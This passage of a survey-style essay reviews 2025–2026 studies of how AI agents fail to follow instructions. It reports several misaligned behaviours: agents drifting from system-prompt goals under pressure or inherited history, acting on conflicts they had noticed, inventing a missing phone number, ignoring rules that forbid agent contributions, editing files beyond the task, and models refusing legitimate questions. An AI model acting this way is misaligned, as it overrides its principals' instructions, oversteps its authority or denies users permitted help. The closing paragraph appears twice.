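In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further in changing the goal, but they trained a judge rather than an agent. For each recording of successful computer use, they had GPT-5.2 write a plausible instruction that the recording doesn't satisfy and identify the step where the mismatch becomes clear. The judge has to mark these pairs as failures, much as Zhao and colleagues' scoring model had to reject altered navigation instructions. It reached 84.7% accuracy at deciding whether a recording showed the task being completed, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. Developers could use such a judge to reward agents, but Song and colleagues report only how well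 it judges.

None of these projects deliberately gives an agent two different goals in the same situation, with a correct run for each. The pairs behind ContextRL come close, since each has two bug reports about the same function and a patch for each. The bugs are artificial, so researchers could put both into one copy of the code, ask the agent to fix only one, and check which it fixes.

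## How current language-model agents fail to follow instructions

When navigation agents failed, they typically moved much like a baseline that couldn't see the instructions. Language-model agents clearly respond to instructions, since people use the same agent for thousands of different tasks. But an agent works under many instructions at once, and it could still act as if some of them were absent, particularly when the rest of its context already suggests what to do.

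### Instruction files for coding agents

Developers who use coding agents often keep standing instructions in a project file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. Two studies from 2026 measured how well agents follow these instructions.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, matched 621 versions of these files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had made in 268 real-world repositories. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the 6,552 that it classified as requiring a concrete action with a visible result in the project's files. An instruction to run a code checker before committing doesn't qualify, because the files don't show whether the agent ran it.

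Another model then wrote a checking script for each instruction, and 4,123 instructions got a script that passed automatic tests. About half of these were dropped because they had no commit that touched a relevant type of file, which left 2,053 instructions and 18,594 checks.

The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either in every relevant commit (54.4% of instructions) or in none (37.3%). This split is partly due to small samples, since the median instruction had only three relevant commits and about a quarter had only one. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86% either always or never.

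The scripts may have produced some of this pattern. When one of the researchers checked 94 scripts, only 67 tested what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a rule used one filename as an illustration, for instance, the script required that exact filename, and so would fail almost every commit. The scripts also checked whole files rather than just the lines the agent had changed, so an edit could pass or fail a naming rule just because the file already followed or broke it.

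Agents followed instructions about implementation (63.6%) more often than instructions about testing (49.2%), the only difference between types of instruction that held up in every check. Copilot averaged 66.0% and Claude Code 52.2%, but some of that gap may be because the two agents' files contain different mixes of instructions.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

An agent can comply with an instruction that had no effect on it, because it might have done the same thing anyway. Measuring the effect takes at least one more condition. Let c(ℓ) be the share of outputs that satisfy the original instruction when the agent receives it, c(∅) the share that satisfy it when the agent receives no such instruction, and c(ℓ′) the share that satisfy it when the agent receives the opposite instruction. Then

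effect of having the instruction = c(ℓ) − c(∅)

effect of its meaning = c(ℓ) − c(ℓ′)

Suppose a file tells the agent to use a common naming style that it would use 95% of the time anyway. A compliance rate of 95% then shows no effect from the instruction. If the file instead asks for an unusual prefix that the agent would never use otherwise, the agent might comply only 20% of the time, but all of that compliance would be due to the instruction.

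Testing an agent with the opposite instruction also helps avoid mistaking a reaction to the instruction's topic for compliance. A line about mocks, which are stand-ins for real components in software tests, might lead an agent to write more of them whether the line recommends or forbids them. Removing the line would then change the number of mocks a lot, while reversing it would change the number very little.

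Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison with agents that weren't given the instruction. They argue that their selection favours project-specific instructions, which agents would be less likely to follow by default. But agents also read the project's code, which often follows the same conventions. When it does, H(ℓ | o) is low, as it is when a robot's scene allows only one task.

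The instructions that agents never followed are more informative. If the script was right, these instructions failed to produce the required behaviour, whatever the agents would have done without them.

Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues that compared agents with and without a context file. Files written by developers slightly raised the share of tasks that agents completed, while files written by language models slightly lowered it. Agents used tools named in the file far more often than tools it didn't name. The files evidently influenced the agents, but comparing agents with and without a file doesn't measure the effect of each instruction in it.

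### One instruction in four wordings

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one instruction to the context files of 86 coding tasks. The agent had to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They didn't run the tasks without this instruction, but an agent would almost never write that comment unprompted, so c(∅) is close to zero. The compliance rate is therefore a good measure of the instruction's effect.

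The instruction had four wordings: a direct command, a command with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function ...") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without the comment ..."). All four require the same thing, so the experiment tests paraphrase invariance but not whether agents respond to a reversed instruction. Agents attempted each task three times with each wording, and an attempt counted as compliant only if every added or changed function had the comment.

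| Model and agent software | Command | Command with reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5 clearly used the instruction. It probably added the comment to more than 78% of the functions it changed, because one missing comment fails the whole attempt. For example, an agent that changes three functions and has an independent 92% chance of marking each one passes 78% of the time.

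Claude Sonnet 5 followed the direct command almost as well, but its compliance fell by 54 points when the same requirement was phrased as a prohibition. This failure is more like base OpenVLA's trouble with paraphrases than the behavior of a policy that acts from the scene alone.

The two open-weight models come closer to ignoring the instruction. But they ran only with qwen-code, so the problem could be the models or how that software presents the file to them.

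Instructions phrased as conditions did worse than both kinds of command in all three combinations where wording made a significant difference. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, so the particular sentences may explain part of the difference. Adding a reason tripled compliance for gpt-oss-120b but lowered it by 22 points for Claude Sonnet 5, so wording that works for one agent may not work for another.

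### Habits that override unusual conditions

The robot policies tested on LIBERO-CF usually did the familiar task when given a new instruction in a familiar scene. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built a similar test for language models. They changed the conditions of 84 maths problems and 80 puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. One puzzle alters a classic question about breeding rabbits, whose answer is the Fibonacci sequence. The rabbits are now permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted "permanently infertile" as "temporarily infertile" and gave the usual answer.

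The researchers compared related models, or settings of one model, with and without long written reasoning. The table gives accuracy on the puzzles and on 34 problems adapted from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | Puzzles, no long reasoning | Puzzles, long reasoning | AIME, no long reasoning | AIME, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
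| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

Long reasoning hurt the Qwen3 models most and made no difference to Gemini on the puzzles. Many of the AIME differences are small, given only 34 problems.

The models often failed even when their reasoning took account of the altered condition, which a separate language model judged from the start of each attempt. For Qwen3-32B with long reasoning, 96% of puzzle attempts took account of the condition, but only 38% of those ended in the right answer. Similarly, the robot policies that Jiang and colleagues probed held information about the requested object but reached for another one.

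Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%. But it lowered accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%, so it isn't a practical remedy. Adding a hint to follow the problem as stated worked better overall. The best of three hints raised accuracy on the altered problems to 42.6% without lowering it on the originals.

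The newest of these models date from spring 2025, and later results suggest that large models and models that reason can avoid this failure. In Farajidizaji and Raina's tests, the largest Qwen3.5 model almost always followed an instruction to answer school science questions incorrectly. Reasoning also improved the performance of the Qwen model that Tang and colleagues trained to control a robot arm.

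### Goals that give way to the agent's history

An agent's record of past actions can suggest a task just as strongly as a familiar puzzle can. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, either maximising profit or minimising emissions, while news items and messages from stakeholders pressed for the other. The researchers measured drift from the goal as

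D = ½ − ½ (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

where B_goal is the money in stocks that serve the goal, B_other is the money in stocks that work against it, and B_total is the whole budget. If the agent has invested everything, D is simply the share invested against the goal. It is 0 for an agent that follows its goal perfectly and 1 for an agent that does the opposite.

GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal under this pressure. Newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund after GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from the goal. With that history in their context, several continued to drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

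The measure counted some unfinished work as drift. In a related test where the goal changed partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings.

Menon and colleagues also came close to testing a reversed instruction. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they edited the system prompt to require minimal emissions and left the rest of the context unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched goals. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched.

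The models that failed seem to have behaved much like the robot arm that is already halfway to the drawer. They inferred their instruction from fifteen steps of profitable investments and acted on it, even though the prompt contradicted it. But these models had followed the system prompt under pressure in the first experiment, so they were able to use it. The test is also unusually hard, because nothing in the context indicates that the goal has changed.

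Keeping a goal is also different from prioritizing the system prompt. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, although they had reliably switched goals when the system prompt changed.

The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where agents ranked patients for treatment, most of the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini.

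### Influence that fades with length

Even without pressure or misleading history, an instruction at the start of a long context can lose influence as more text follows it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how quickly a prompt's influence on a model's internal state fades. Xiang gave each model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the internal states t tokens into that text. Any difference between the states had to come from the prompts.

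In all but the first layers of trained models, the consistent part of this difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), with α mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, it falls by three quarters between the 100th token and the 1,000th. The effect of changing one word started smaller but shrank about as fast as the effect of replacing the whole prompt.

The basic cause is dilution. If a model spreads its attention evenly over a prompt of P tokens and i later tokens, the prompt's share is

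P / (P + i)

A prompt of 30 tokens gets 23% of the attention after 100 further tokens and 3% after 1,000. Later tokens can also pass on information they took from the prompt, which slows the decline. Xiang proves that, under two conditions on the model's attention scores and activations, the difference in a model with L layers is at most

C · P (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C is a constant that depends on the model. If the text continues long enough, the prompt's direct influence must therefore approach zero.

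For trained models, C is so large that the theorem sets no useful limit at the lengths Xiang measured. Trained models don't spread their attention evenly. If the prompt's tokens have attention scores that are higher than the others' by b, the prompt's share becomes

P eᵇ / (P eᵇ + i)

With P = 30 and b = 10, the prompt still gets 87% of the attention after 100,000 tokens, compared with 0.03% if b is zero. An advantage of 10 is plausible, because Xiang found typical gaps of 17 to 18 between the highest and lowest scores in the early layers of a small trained model. A model can therefore keep using a distant instruction if it has learned to give that instruction higher attention scores.

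Xiang also tested a remedy that increases b in proportion to the logarithm of t. It made the models follow instructions more often and only slightly worsened their predictions of ordinary text, but it made them repeat the instruction in their output. In conversations, a constant increase of the same average size worked as well.

The measurements cover models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and about 2,000 tokens of text, far less than the context of a typical coding agent. The text was also unrelated to the prompts, whereas in ordinary use a model's own output reflects the instruction. For example, the first paragraph of a French translation shows that the rest should be in French. An agent's past actions can preserve its goal in the same way, but they can also preserve a mistake, which may be why models that took over from GPT-4o-mini continued its drift.

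Longer context doesn't always reduce compliance. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an experiment with coding agents in which neither the length of the context file nor an instruction's position in it affected compliance. The result doesn't settle how well agents comply late in a long session, the problem ContextRL was designed to address.

### Instructions an agent should not carry out

Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, tested agents that operate a device by looking at its screen and choosing actions such as clicking or typing. They left the screenshots unchanged but rewrote ordinary instructions so that the agent couldn't sensibly carry them out and should instead stop and report the problem. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as one to click the delete button to save a file. Others conflicted with the screen, such as one to click the red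 button when every button was blue.

| Agent | Success on ordinary instructions | Success on self-contradictory instructions | Success on instructions that conflict with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5, told to check first | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to check first | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
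| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, told to check first | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, with ConflictGuard | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

Given a self-contradictory instruction, GPT-5 chose the type of action that the original instruction required in 76% of cases. Huang and colleagues call the failure overcompliance, but an agent that ignores part of its instruction could also produce this result. For example, if the original instruction was to click "save", an agent that follows the new wording literally might click "delete", while one that overlooks the change would click "save". This measure treats them alike because both actions are clicks. The researchers describe agents that followed the literal wording, but they don't report how common this was.

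Telling agents to check first helped most of the models, so many of them could detect the conflict. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then acted anyway, much like the tool-using agent that noticed a missing phone number and invented one. ConflictGuard, the researchers' method, combines the instruction to check with a change to the model's internal activations that makes stopping more likely. It applies the change only when the activations show signs of a conflict. When the researchers applied it to every instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B's success on ordinary instructions fell from 70.8% to 46.2%.

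Methods that amplify an instruction's influence could make agents carry out even more of these commands, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose an agent given a contradictory command has a 60% probability of clicking and a 40% probability of stopping, compared with 30% and 70% without the command. Contrastive decoding with α = 1 would raise the probability of clicking from 60% to 84%. Amplifying a developer's instruction to check for conflicts would make agents carry out fewer of these commands, but it might also stop legitimate tasks, just as raising the system prompt strength led models to refuse legitimate questions.

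Coding agents can also act when a rule forbids it. Some open-source projects forbid agents to contribute, and Tsuchida and colleagues cite a test in which none of four models ever complied with such rules, even when the prompt included the rule's exact text. By the measure of effect above, the models ignored the instruction. But the rule also competes with a request to fix something, so the models may have understood it and given the request priority.

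### Scores for recent models

In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in conversations that end only when the model fails three turns in a row. A simulated user adds, changes or removes requirements between turns, and sometimes switches topics or returns to an earlier one. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3.0 Pro lasted 16.4 turns and succeeded in 11.4, while Mistral Large 3 lasted 7.9 and succeeded in 3.9.

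After a failed turn, GPT-5 met every requirement in the next turn only 29% of the time. Requirements accumulate during the conversation and make later turns harder, so these results don't show that instructions lose their effect as a conversation gets longer.

Those models date from 2025. Among the newer results, Claude Opus 5's 78% on the "# @tracked" instruction is the clearest measure of an instruction's effect. Tsuchida and colleagues also cite OctoBench, a 2026 benchmark in which coding agents complied with individual policies 79.75% to 85.64% of the time. OctoBench covers many kinds of policy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with a test of one arbitrary comment.

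Compliance scores also miss some failures that matter to developers. An agent can do everything a user asks and still exceed its authority, for example by changing files that the task didn't involve. Testing whether its behaviour changes when the instruction does may not reveal this, because the agent might complete both tasks correctly and overstep each time.

An agent can do everything a user asks and still exceed its authority, for example by changing files unrelated to the task. Changing the instruction and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes might not reveal this, because the agent could complete both tasks correctly and overstep each time.
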